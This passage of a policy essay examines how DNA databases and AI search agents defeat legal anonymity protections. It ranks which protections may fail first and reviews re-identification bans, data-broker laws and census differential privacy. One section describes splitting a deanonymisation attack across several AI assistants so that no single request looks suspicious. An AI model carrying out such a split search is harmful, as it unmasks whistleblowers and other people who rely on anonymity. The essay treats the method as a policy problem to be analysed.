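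In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60 per cent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Finding a relative does not by itself identify the person, but the researchers estimated that family trees and basic demographic facts could then narrow the search to one or two people, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. Sperm banks routinely gave parents such facts to help them choose a donor.

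Erlich was chief science officer of MyHeritage, a testing company whose data the study used, so he had an interest in the subject but little reason to alarm his customers. The study also estimated that a database of about 3 million people would expose almost any American of European descent. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a later review, repeats the equivalent estimate that a database covering 2 per cent of a population is enough. It also describes how the 2018 researchers found an anonymous study participant's surname through relatives who had uploaded their DNA.

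A simple calculation shows why so few people are needed. If every couple has 2.5 children, a person has on average 7.5 first cousins, 37.5 second cousins and 187.5 third cousins, or about 230 in all. If a fraction f of the population has taken a test, the chance that at least one of n cousins has done so is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For someone with 230 cousins, the chance that at least one has taken a DNA test is about 68 per cent when one person in 200 has been tested and 99 per cent when one in 50 has. Real searches succeed less often because some third cousins share too little DNA to show up as relatives. People whose relatives rarely take tests, including many Americans without European ancestry, stayed anonymous for longer.

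For donor-conceived people, DNA databases had probably crossed the threshold before the study came out. Ancestry, the largest testing company, passed 10 million customers during 2018, and anyone could join by buying a test. The 3 million figure mattered most for police, who were searching smaller public databases.

### Whether the law changed first

The order of events differs from country to country.

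| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Sweden gives donor-conceived people a right to learn the donor's name |
| April 2005 | The UK ends anonymity for new donors |
| November 2005 | *New Scientist* reports that a 15-year-old traced his donor with the help of a mail-order DNA test |
| 2017 | The Australian state of Victoria opens its older donor records |
| 2018 | Erlich and colleagues publish their estimate |
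| 2022 | Colorado passes a law ending anonymous donation |
| 2025 | Colorado's rule starts to apply to newly collected eggs and sperm |

The UK ended anonymity for new egg and sperm donors before DNA tests made it hard to guarantee, because ministers accepted that children had an interest in knowing their origins. People conceived with eggs or sperm from donors who registered after the change can ask for the donor's name once they turn 18, and the first of them reached that age in 2023. Earlier donors stay anonymous in law unless they choose otherwise, but DNA tests have since undermined their anonymity.

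The tests also weaken the newer British rule, because a family that finds the donor through a relative does not have to wait 18 years. In 2023 the country's fertility regulator recommended that the law require clinics to warn donors and patients about this.

Colorado passed its donor law after anonymity had already failed. The law requires donors to agree that an adult child can learn who they are. Its supporters argued that clinics could no longer honestly promise anonymity. The law stops clinics from making new promises they cannot keep, but it does not protect donors who relied on earlier ones.

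Clinics had already recruited those earlier donors by promising anonymity. The donors bore most of the loss, together with their partners and children who may not have known about the donation. Some parents lost control over when to tell a child, and some adults learned from a DNA test bought out of curiosity that the man who raised them was not their genetic father.

One sperm bank tried to enforce donor anonymity by contract. In 2019 a mother in Oregon who had used a DNA test for her young daughter contacted a relative of the donor. The bank threatened her with a $20,000 penalty and refused to release the remaining sperm she had bought. Such a contract may deter customers, but it does not bind their children, because the children did not sign it.

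Victoria gave donor-conceived people the right to learn the names of donors whom clinics had promised to keep anonymous. It let those donors refuse contact and made ignoring a refusal an offence. A donor whom a stranger finds through a DNA testing website has no similar protection.

The end of anonymity also brought benefits. Many donor-conceived people had wanted information about their donors for years, sometimes for medical reasons. Anonymity had also hidden misconduct. In Indiana, adults found by comparing DNA tests that the fertility doctor Donald Cline had secretly used his own sperm to treat their mothers. The state made such deception a crime in 2019. Surden's advice to restore only the protections worth having applies here, since many legislators would not want to restore donor anonymity even if they could.

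### From donors to witnesses

Donor anonymity failed because millions of people bought DNA tests to learn about their ancestry. Photographs that could expose a witness accumulate in a similar way, as friends and strangers post pictures for their own reasons. Being careful gives donors and witnesses only limited protection, and a law that punishes officials for leaking a file does not apply to the people who supply the data.

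The donor case also suggests that an early report of someone being traced can show that a method works without showing how many people it could identify. Erlich and colleagues measured that for DNA databases 13 years after the teenager's search in 2005. Klette's case is similar evidence about faces. The 13-year delay is a poor guide to how soon face search could identify many people, though, because DNA databases grew only as fast as people bought tests, while enormous collections of photographs already exist.

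Who is searching also matters. A donor-conceived person carries half of the donor's DNA and can lawfully compare it with other people's. They usually want a name or a medical history, and can wait for more relatives to join a DNA database. A criminal group looking for a witness starts without such a sample and has to act while finding the witness is still useful to it.

How governments respond to one failure is also weak evidence of how they will respond to another. Legislators had reasons to let donor anonymity end, but prosecutors need witnesses, so governments have a strong reason to spend more on hiding them. If someone discovers a witness's new identity, the marshals can move the family again, but they cannot change the witness's face, so the same photographs remain a risk after each move.

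## Forecasts: which protections fail first

Donor anonymity has already failed, and expungement has lost much of its effect. Nobody appears to have published a forecast that ranks laws by how soon cheap identification will defeat them. Existing forecasts cover risks or technologies.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. The experts rated dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information as the five most severe risks, ahead of loss of privacy. The severity scale ran up to a million deaths or damage to a whole civilisation, so the ratings are of little use for comparing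 laws whose failures harm one person at a time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 other Delphi studies on AI, which covered health care, manufacturing and general capability, but apparently not re-identification. The public prediction platforms do not seem to have a question on it either.

The annual privacy forecast from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), covers six technologies chosen for their privacy risk and expected market growth, including AI companions and software that monitors exams. The EDPS warned that systems of AI agents may combine personal data in unforeseen ways and build revealing profiles. But it expected specialised agents for particular industries to come first and regarded fully autonomous multi-agent systems as unfinished research. Three months later, Lermen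 and colleagues published their results, which needed only a single general-purpose agent.

Other writers forecast a direction but give no date. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, expects an "era of mass spying". He distinguishes spying, which records what people said, from surveillance, which records where they went and whom they met. Kamp and Weinbaum, in *The myth of anonymization*, wrote that irreversible anonymisation was becoming harder and might become impossible. Neither article compares one legal protection with another.

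### How earlier forecasts turned out

Surden's 2007 article contains a forecast, now old enough to check, about radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which are tiny and transmit an identifying number to a reader several feet away. He assumed that shops would tag most goods and that nobody would encrypt or disable the tags. A stranger could then learn what was in a closed briefcase, and might draw a false conclusion about, for example, a headteacher carrying a magazine confiscated from a pupil. Each can of soda would have its own number, so someone who picked up an empty can could trace the buyer.

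Little of this happened. Clothing shops adopted the tags in very large numbers, mainly to count stock, but most groceries still carry ordinary barcodes, and scanning strangers' bags never became common. The can was also a poor example, because, as Surden warns in his footnotes, metal and some liquids can block the signal.

People still lost much of the privacy he worried about. Loyalty schemes, card payments and phones now link them to what they buy and where they go. CPJ, which defends press freedom, says companies sell and reuse data after it leaves a phone, so journalists find it hard to confirm whether anyone has used it to target them. In May 2026 US lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon about reports that someone had used commercially available data to target American forces.

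Surden's forecast was conditional, and shops only partly met the condition, so it was not simply right or wrong. He correctly identified the interest at risk and predicted that falling costs would threaten it, but a different technology lowered the costs.

In an article circulated in 2009 and published in 2010, the American law professor Paul Ohm made the bolder claim that anonymisation had already failed, because data could be useful or perfectly anonymous but never both. His main evidence was Sweeney's work, the AOL release and the Netflix attack, and he urged lawmakers to stop relying on the removal of identifiers.

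This has held up well as a claim about data. In recent experiments, redacted hospital notes and interviews stayed useful but still revealed who some of the people were. As a claim about how much danger people were in, it was about 15 years early. A year after Ohm's article appeared, El Emam and colleagues found few known attacks, and for a long time an attacker still needed a specialist's skills. Meanwhile, people lost privacy through hacked databases containing their names and through the sale of location data. In 2021 a Catholic news site used commercial location records to link a senior church official's phone to a dating app, and he resigned. The records carried no names, so this was the kind of attack Ohm had in mind, but it required a motivated buyer and a valuable target.

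Lawmakers mostly ignored his advice. HIPAA still uses its list of 18 identifiers, and the GDPR kept the exemption for anonymous data.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014) asked technologists and other experts the broader question of whether a trusted and widely accepted system of privacy rights would exist by 2025. Of 2,511 respondents, 55 per cent said no and 45 per cent said yes. The majority was right on any ordinary reading, but the respondents were volunteers and did not represent experts in general. One optimist predicted an international consensus that would harmonise national privacy rules by 2025. The pessimists worried mainly about governments and companies tracking people, and about connected devices in the home. Software that identifies who wrote an anonymous post was not among the main themes.

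A forecast should name the protection that will fail and leave open which tool will defeat it. Anonymous speech, for example, could lose its protection without any AI. Lermen and colleagues report that researchers recovered internet addresses for 66 per cent of the posts on an economists' job forum by exploiting a weakness in how the site generated user names. The age checks that Techdirt expects under the KIDS Act could also tie accounts to real people.

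The other lesson is that a method can take years to go from demonstration to common use. It took 13 years in the case of donors. The delay may be shorter for AI, because general-purpose agents already do the work and AI has tended to advance faster than forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a 2016 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

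### Scoring the protections

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Each protection gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six factors, and a higher total means it is likely to fail sooner.

- Law: does any rule bind the person who does the identifying? (2 if none does)
- Pool: how few candidates does the searcher start with? (2 if there are at most a few hundred)
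- Data: how much named material is there to compare with? (2 if there is plenty)
- Value: how much is a match worth to the people likely to look? (2 if it is worth a great deal)
- Secrecy: can someone search without anyone finding out? (2 if nobody is likely to)
- Test: does the legal test adjust as technology improves? (2 if it does not)

| Protection | Law | Pool | Data | Value | Secrecy | Test | Total |
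|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's confidential report | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Expunged criminal record | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Anonymous speaker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Jane Doe plaintiff | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| US health notes under Safe Harbor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| UK sexual offence complainant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| EU pseudonymised free text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
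| Protected witness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Speakers, Jane Does and patients score 2 on law because the rules bind courts, litigants and hospitals but leave a stranger mostly free to search. For other groups, the law restricts some of what a searcher might do. An employer may not punish the person who wrote a complaint, and a British newspaper may not print a complainant's name, though both may try to work out who the person is.

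The pool of candidates is smallest where the searcher knows the setting. An employer looks among its staff, a landlord already has the applicant's name, and the people most curious about a complainant often know the defendant's family. A patient is one among hundreds of thousands, and a witness could be anywhere in the country. But a large pool may do less to prevent identification from text than from faces. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate, with a large margin of error, that among a million accounts their system would still match about 35 per cent of Reddit users to their earlier activity at 90 per cent precision.

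Employers have years of staff email, and data brokers have old court records, so both score 2 on data. The amount of data also grows even without better technology. Tianshi Li points out in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) that more of the interviewed scientists may become identifiable as they publish the work they described. Agents also use unusual sources, and Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred time zones from the timestamps that programmers leave when they save code.

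A typical patient's identity is worth almost nothing to a stranger, while a witness's may be worth a great deal to a criminal group. Secrecy is lower for witnesses, complainants and Jane Does because people who look for them often want to publish the name or act on it. The legal test score is 0 where officials or publishers must respond to present conditions, as the marshals must when they decide what a witness needs, and 2 where the law's text refers to a fixed list, a single file or a court order.

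Donor anonymity tests the scoring method. It gets 10 points for 2018, when it was collapsing, but it also gets 8 for 2005, enough to put it fourth in the table, even though DNA databases were then so small that most donors were safe. The 2005 score is too high because the method adds points, whereas the inequality in the opening section multiplies the value of a match by the chance of success. When that chance is close to zero, the other factors can't make up for it. Health notes and protected witnesses both score 0 on pool, so they should rank lower in a forecast than their totals suggest.

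Changing the weights changes the lower half of the order much more than the top.

| Protection | Equal weights | Pool and Data doubled | Law, Secrecy and Test doubled | Value tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's report | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Expunged record | 10 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Anonymous speaker | 9 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Jane Doe plaintiff | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| US health notes | 7 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
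| UK complainant | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| EU free text | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Protected witness | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Whistleblowers, people with expunged records and anonymous speakers rank in the top three under every weighting. Health notes rank fourth when gaps in the law count most, and last when motive does. Witnesses rise from last place under equal weights to joint fourth when motive counts triple, so anyone who thinks determined enemies are the main danger has reason to worry about witnesses much more than their equal-weight rank would justify.

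### Reasons to expect slower failure

There are few documented real attacks. Most demonstrations come from researchers, and there is no known case of an employer using AI to find and punish a whistleblower. This could be because searches happen in secret or because hardly anyone bothers to search.

Even a successful method may harm few people. Suppose a million people write under pseudonyms, one in a thousand has somebody who would pay to know their name, and half of those searches succeed. On these invented figures, 500 people are identified, so the protection has failed for people with enemies, but the other 999,500 writers notice no change.

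There is a good argument that patients and occasional posters are unlikely to be identified because few people have a motive to try. The argument weakens as the price of a search falls, because people need less reason to run a cheap one. Li's attempts to identify interviewed scientists cost less than $0.50 each and took about four minutes, so a curious colleague could try the same thing.

False matches should discourage anyone who has to justify a decision. The best method Lermen and colleagues found for removing them compares thousands of proposed matches, so it suits a government or data company better than a manager with one anonymous letter. The manager can still use the agent's confidence rating, which Wen and Li found to be a fairly good guide to whether a match is correct.

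Legal deterrence works best on organisations that keep records and have a lot to lose, such as most large employers and hospitals. It works badly on criminals, and its effect on governments is hard to assess. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of the rules. Where the law permits a search, the supplier's terms may be the remaining limit. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that a Pentagon pilot contract for Anthropic's Claude prohibited mass domestic surveillance. In May 2026, during a public dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their models.

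The most serious objection is that people can use AI to hide as well as to search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested a system that rewrites interview transcripts and lets the user decide how much to obscure. Its adaptive versions cut the number of people identified to between 0 and 7 out of 53, depending on the attacker. At worst that is 13 per cent, while the editing methods that Wen and Li tested left more than a third exposed. The system can use models that run on the user's own computer, and the user can first run a search agent on their own text to see which details could identify them.

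That result gives good reason to doubt that careful writers will lose their anonymity soon. Rewriting helps less with text that is already public, and many pseudonymous accounts go back years. A released transcript also has to withstand later attackers, and the same paper reports that a 2023 rewriting method became much more vulnerable as attackers' models improved. Simple one-pass rewriting, which is what most people would do with a chatbot, protected the transcripts less well. A whistleblower also has to keep the details that make a complaint worth investigating, even if they could identify the writer.

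### The forecast

A law can fail by silent loss, bypass or overload. In silent loss, someone identifies people and nobody finds out. In bypass, a court-order requirement or a seal still restricts access to records, but the searcher no longer needs them. In overload, so much information counts as identifying that nobody can apply the law as intended.

A protection counts as failed in this forecast once a searcher who spends as much as a match is worth to them would succeed at least one time in four. That threshold is arbitrary, and the definition depends on what a searcher could do, whether or not anyone does it. The probabilities are judgements as of December 2026, and a difference of ten percentage points between two of them means little.

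| Protection | Likely failure | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | Event to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expunged record | Bypass | 90% | 95% | An audit with volunteers finds that private checks still reveal a quarter of cleared records |
| Whistleblower's report | Silent loss | 75% | 90% | A court or regulator finds that an employer used AI to identify a reporter |
| Anonymous speaker with years of posts | Bypass | 70% | 85% | A plaintiff names an anonymous critic in a lawsuit, without a subpoena, after an AI search |
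| Jane Doe plaintiff | Bypass | 45% | 70% | A judge withdraws a pseudonym because AI users have already worked out the name |
| UK complainant | Silent loss, then overload | 35% | 60% | Prosecutors bring a case over a name that someone obtained from an AI system |
| EU pseudonymised free text | Silent loss, then overload | 30% | 55% | A regulator rules that "anonymous" text was personal data because an agent could identify its authors |
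| US health notes | Silent loss | 5% | 20% | Researchers repeat the NYU Langone test with a web-searching agent and name a quarter of patients |
| Protected witness | Silent loss | 5% | 15% | The marshals withdraw or narrow their claim that nobody who followed the rules has been killed |

For the first six protections, the event would support the forecast that they fail, but for health notes and witnesses it would count against the forecast that they hold.

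Expunged records rank first because data brokers' copying had already done most of the damage before AI agents arrived. Whistleblowers rank ahead of anonymous speakers because employers have a head start in identifying them. The whistleblower ranking is less certain because nobody has published a test of identification on workplace email. A company could run one with volunteers, and a success rate well below one in four would be a good reason to move whistleblowers down the list.

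For speakers there is direct evidence from Lermen and colleagues' tests, in which agents passed the threshold on Hacker News and roughly reached or passed it on Reddit. But the people in those tests had revealed their names somewhere, and people who try to hide may be harder to find, so the estimate is 70 per cent rather than higher. For someone who has posted only a few times, the estimates would be about 10 per cent by 2028 and 25 per cent by 2031.

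Jane Does, British complainants and Europeans who write free text on forms rank in the middle because their exposure depends on how much detail a complaint, a news report or a form contains. Under the British law, as under the GDPR, silent loss would probably come before overload. Health notes rank low because the best published attack named 0.34 per cent of patients, and an agent would have to do about 74 times better to name one in four. A patient with a rare disease and a public profile is much more likely to be identified than the average patient.

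If none of the first three events has happened by the end of 2028, the forecast will have lost some support, but more for some protections than for others. Background checks are easy to audit, so an audit showing that expungement still works would be strong evidence against the forecast. A lack of court findings about whistleblowers would be weak evidence, because employees are not expected to discover when that protection fails. If compulsory age checks end anonymous speech before AI searches do, the forecast will have been right about which interest would be lost but wrong about the cause, as Surden's was.

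### Earliest and gravest

Expungement is the protection most likely to fail first, but a failure of witness protection would do the most harm to each person affected. Expungement concerns millions of people, and losing it typically means losing a job or a flat. Witness protection has covered fewer than 20,000 people in more than half a century, and its failure could kill them.

Whistleblowers rank near the top both for how early they are likely to lose their cover and for how much harm follows. They can lose their careers, and the public can lose the information they would have reported. Speakers are harder to rank. A forum user who complains about a builder risks a lawsuit, while a dissident whom a government identifies may risk prison. Lermen and colleagues list dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely targets of governments. The forecast averages over both kinds of speaker,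 so it understates the danger to the dissident, because a government has more money and data than a builder and less to fear from the law.

Intelligence services face the same problem as witness programmes because their officers live under false identities. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will help adversaries' surveillance and make fieldwork harder for officers, though it also describes limits to what AI can do. That supports a low but rising probability that witness protection will fail.

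A low probability of failure is no reason to deal with witnesses last. Someone with a cleared record can dispute a bad report after it appears, and a dismissed whistleblower can sue. For witnesses, the event in the table is the marshals withdrawing their claim, which would happen only after somebody had died. Removing old photographs and keeping new ones offline takes years, so officials would have to begin while the chance of failure is still around 5 per cent.

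## Laws built to adapt, and how they have performed

The forecast assumes that current laws stay the same. Some lawmakers, regulators and judges have already tried to write rules that keep working as identification gets cheaper, and several of these rules have been in force long enough to have a track record.

### Scheduled review

The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States, covers studies that obtain "identifiable private information", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. Private information is identifiable when the investigator knows who the subject is or could "readily" find out. Research on other data usually needs neither ethics review nor the subjects' consent.

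In January 2017 HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies revised the Common Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revision requires them to consult experts in data matching and re-examine what "identifiable" means. The text, reproduced in UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, requires the first review within one year and further reviews at least every four years. The agencies must also assess which analytic techniques produce identifiable information and publish a list of any they find. Heather Pierce of the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, said at the time that the duty "allows the rule to adapt as technology changes".

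The revised rule took effect in 2018, so the first review was due in 2019 and the second by 2023. Neither seems to have produced a new definition or a list of techniques. *Our Theater of Anonymity* (Meeder and Doerr, 2025) reports that ethics boards still think of identifiable data as names, home addresses and other details that would quickly show an investigator who someone is.

The agencies had little reason to hurry. Sixteen bodies had to agree, and the rule sets no consequence for missing the deadline. A wider definition would also bring a great deal of research under review. In 2015 the agencies proposed requiring consent for research on stored blood and tissue even when no names were attached, but they dropped the idea, partly because it would have made existing collections unusable.

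Boards could have adapted without any review, because what counts as "readily" already changes as identification gets easier. An investigator who can identify an interviewed scientist for a few dollars can do so readily in the ordinary sense of the word. Boards have instead applied the word as if it referred to a short, fixed list of identifiers.

Meeder and Doerr do not want a stricter version of the same test. They point out that many people with rare diseases would accept some privacy risk in return for research, and that a wider definition could block studies those patients want. They would have boards ask the affected communities how to balance privacy against research. This addresses consent better than it addresses outsiders, because a community's agreement does not bind a stranger who downloads the data.

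Quebec's regulation on anonymisation, in force since 2024, requires organisations to reassess periodically whether information they have anonymised is still anonymous, given new technology. The interval depends on how much risk remained at the last assessment. If the information is no longer anonymous, privacy law applies to it again. This goes further than the EDPB's draft, which only recommends periodic checks and excuses many older assessments.

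Quebec's design does not need 16 agencies to agree. Its weakness is that holders judge their own anonymisation and have an obvious interest in finding that nothing has changed. Holders also can't reassess copies they have already given away. Quebec's regulator does not appear to have published any decision enforcing the duty, and organisations have had to keep a register of their anonymisations only since January 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well the design works.

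### Bans on identifying people

A legislature can also forbid identification itself. Section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. The maximum penalty is a fine. The Act provides defences for people who act in the public interest, and for researchers who test the safety of a dataset and promptly report what they find.

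The offence protects files from which an organisation has removed the names. When people choose their own handles on a forum, no controller has de-identified their data, so someone who works out their names probably does not commit the offence. The same is probably true of someone who identifies the author of an anonymous letter to a bank.

Other jurisdictions define the forbidden act differently.

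| Jurisdiction | Forbidden act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Knowingly or recklessly re-identifying data without the controller's consent | A fine |
| Japan | Comparing anonymised data with other information in order to identify someone | A year in prison, for defying the regulator's order to stop |
| South Korea | Processing pseudonymised data in order to identify someone | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
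| Quebec | Identifying or trying to identify someone from anonymised data, or from de-identified data without the holder's permission | For companies, C$25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if higher |

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution for any of these acts, after more than eight years in the UK's case. *First prosecution under DPA 2018?* (2019), a post on the British legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, discusses what its author thought was the first conviction under the Act. A former council officer in Dorset had committed the neighbouring offence under section 170, which covers obtaining personal data without the controller's consent. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) later said it had investigated 92 cases under section 170 and closed 67. Of those, 48 ended with no further action, 13 with a caution,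 five with a conviction and one with an acquittal.

The empty record probably reflects poor detection rather than universal obedience to the law. An employee who takes customer files usually leaves a trace in the employer's access logs, but someone who downloads a public dataset and works out a patient's name leaves nothing for the hospital to find. If prosecutors caught one offender in 10,000, a £10,000 fine would add £1 to the expected cost of an attempt.

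In *Is Data De-Identification Dead?*, the law professor Michael Geist makes a different objection. He argues that earlier Canadian proposals to prohibit organisations from re-identifying data assume that re-identification is deliberate. An AI system can now piece together someone's identity from scattered fragments during a routine prompt, without anyone deciding to identify them. Ko and colleagues showed that this can happen in tests where models matched people while answering ordinary business questions.

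Geist's objection is strongest against the Japanese rule, which depends on the person's purpose. The British offence covers recklessness, but in English criminal law that generally means knowing of a risk and unreasonably taking it. An analyst who did not know that a model might match two tables would not be reckless. That excuse will become less plausible as the risk becomes better known, at least for people who handle data professionally.

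South Korea has the best answer to the problem because its law also covers accidental identification. If processing pseudonymised data produces information that identifies someone, the organisation must immediately stop processing the data, then retrieve and destroy that information. But the rule works only if somebody notices that a person has been identified, and an AI model may use the identification in its reasoning without mentioning it in its answer.

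Geist would supplement these bans with audits of what AI systems infer, and with limits on combining and disclosing inferred profiles. A regulator could audit a commercial assistant much as Ko and colleagues did, by giving it an innocent question and two tables with one person in common. Audits would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

Bans on re-identification can also expose researchers who find weaknesses to prosecution. In 2016, Australia's government introduced a bill to make re-identification an offence, after University of Melbourne researchers decrypted doctors' identifying numbers in a health dataset the government had published. Critics warned that the bill would deter such research, and it lapsed in 2019. Britain's defence for testers reduces the risk, but only for researchers who meet its conditions.

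### Controls on data and tools

A rule can apply before anyone runs a search, by restricting how the data needed to identify people is collected. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

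Europe's earlier experience with the face-search company Clearview AI suggests that the fines may be hard to collect. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company about €90 million in total under the GDPR. Clearview disputed that European law applied to it, and there is no sign that it has paid. The AI Act's ban also covers only faces. Forum posts can identify people too, but no equivalent rule covers scraping them to work out who wrote them.

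Under its Delete Act of 2023, California built a system that lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Residents could file requests from January 2026, and brokers had to start processing them that August. Brokers must check for new requests every 45 days and face a penalty of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

The state has enforced the duty to register. In 2025 it settled with Background Alert, a company that drew inferences from billions of public records and advertised how "scary" the results could be. The company agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine. It is too early to tell how many records brokers have deleted.

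The law mostly exempts publicly available information, including government records, and data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Those exemptions cover much of the data that harms people with expunged convictions, whose old court records reach employers through background-check companies. An AI agent that searches the open web for one customer may not count as a broker under the law. Deletion still makes it more expensive to find home addresses and relatives, which a cheap search found easily in Paleka and colleagues' study.

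New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects fewer people, but much more strongly. In 2020 a lawyer who had compiled information about the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families demand that a company or website stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted telephone numbers, and the recipient has ten business days to comply. A 2023 amendment set damages of at least $1,000 per violation and let people assign their claims to someone else.

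The amendment produced far more enforcement than any of the re-identification bans. Atlas Data Privacy, a company to which about 19,000 people had assigned their claims, sued some 150 businesses in early 2024. The defendants argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but a federal judge refused to strike it down. The federal appeals court then asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what degree of fault the statute requires. Critics regard the lawsuits as a business built on statutory damages, which may be true, but the lawsuits also show how a legislature can make S large without relying on prosecutors.

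Daniel's Law can also restrict ordinary reporting. Charlie Kratovil, a journalist in New Brunswick, learned from a public record that the city's police director lived about two hours away in Cape May. He wanted to publish the address, and the director invoked the law. In 2025 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Kratovil. The court thought he could inform the public well enough by reporting that the director lived in Cape May, which he was still free to do. That distinction would be hard to maintain if readers who knew the town could find the house with one prompt.

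### Refusing one step at a time

Lawmakers could require AI companies to make their models refuse to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, an instruction to refuse led to considerably fewer identifications. Attackers who never ask for a name are harder to stop this way.

Suppose someone wants to identify an anonymous nurse who posts about her hospital. The attacker asks one assistant to summarise the posts as a short biography, which is a normal request, and asks a second to turn the biography into web searches. The attacker then pastes in ten staff profiles and asks which best fits a job description, which looks like recruitment. No single company sees all three requests.

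Flagging suspicious requests does not help much, because legitimate ones are far more common. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant receives 10 million requests a day to summarise text, and 100 of them are part of an attempt to identify someone. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 attack requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. A filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate to avoid this problem.

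Companies can more easily recognise an account that submits thousands of profiles in a week, each followed by a similar search, than a curious neighbour looking up one person. A legal duty to watch for bulk use would therefore be more practical than a general duty to refuse identification. It would also require companies to examine what their customers type, which would reduce their customers' privacy.

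### A mathematical guarantee

All of these designs try to make identification harder or riskier. The US Census Bureau tried a method whose protection does not depend on how hard anyone searches. Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the data a particular person or business supplied. The ban applies however expensive identification is, so the Bureau can safely publish less as technology improves.

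Subtracting one exact table from another can reveal information about individuals, as in the EDPB's example of the sixth engineer's pay. The Bureau tested a much larger version of this attack on its 2010 census tables. It reconstructed a record for each of about 309 million people, compared the records with commercial data, and confirmed that it had correctly named 52 million of them, or 17 per cent. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that chance could explain much of the apparent success in reconstructing records.

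In December 2018 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. The method adds random noise to published figures, as Richter and Kusner's does to counts of reports, but it limits the ratio between two probabilities instead of the difference:

P(result, if the person is in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result, if the person is not)

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection.

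Suppose a block has three children, and a stranger who knows about two of them wonders whether there is a third. The Bureau could add a random whole number k to the count, with probability ⅓ × (½)^|k|. The number is zero a third of the time, and larger errors are rarer. This gives an ε of about 0.69, since e^0.69 is about 2.

| Published count | Probability if there are three children | Probability if there are two |
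|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other. If the stranger thought there was an even chance of a third child and the published figure is 3, that chance rises to two in three. No other value the Bureau could have published for this figure would raise it further, whatever other data the stranger holds and however good their AI agent is. Other tables could still raise it, so the Bureau has to divide one total ε among everything it publishes.

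The noise makes the counts less accurate. The average error in this example is 1⅓ children, which is large for a block with three children but trivial for a city. Adding up 1,000 noisy block counts cancels some of the error, but the total will still typically be off by about 63. The Bureau reduced this problem by also measuring larger areas directly.

To make the 2020 redistricting tables accurate enough to use, the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the data on people. At that level the formula allows a ratio of about 28 million, compared with 2 in the example, so the proof alone gave an individual very little protection. The noise did make the Bureau's own simulated attacks less successful, which is useful evidence, but the mathematical guarantee was meant to reduce the need for such tests.

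### How the noise became a political issue

The Census Bureau added no noise to the numbers used to divide seats in Congress among the states. For drawing voting districts, it released more detailed data that did contain noise, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Alabama, supported by 16 other states, sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from adding noise to the redistricting data, but a federal court denied its request.

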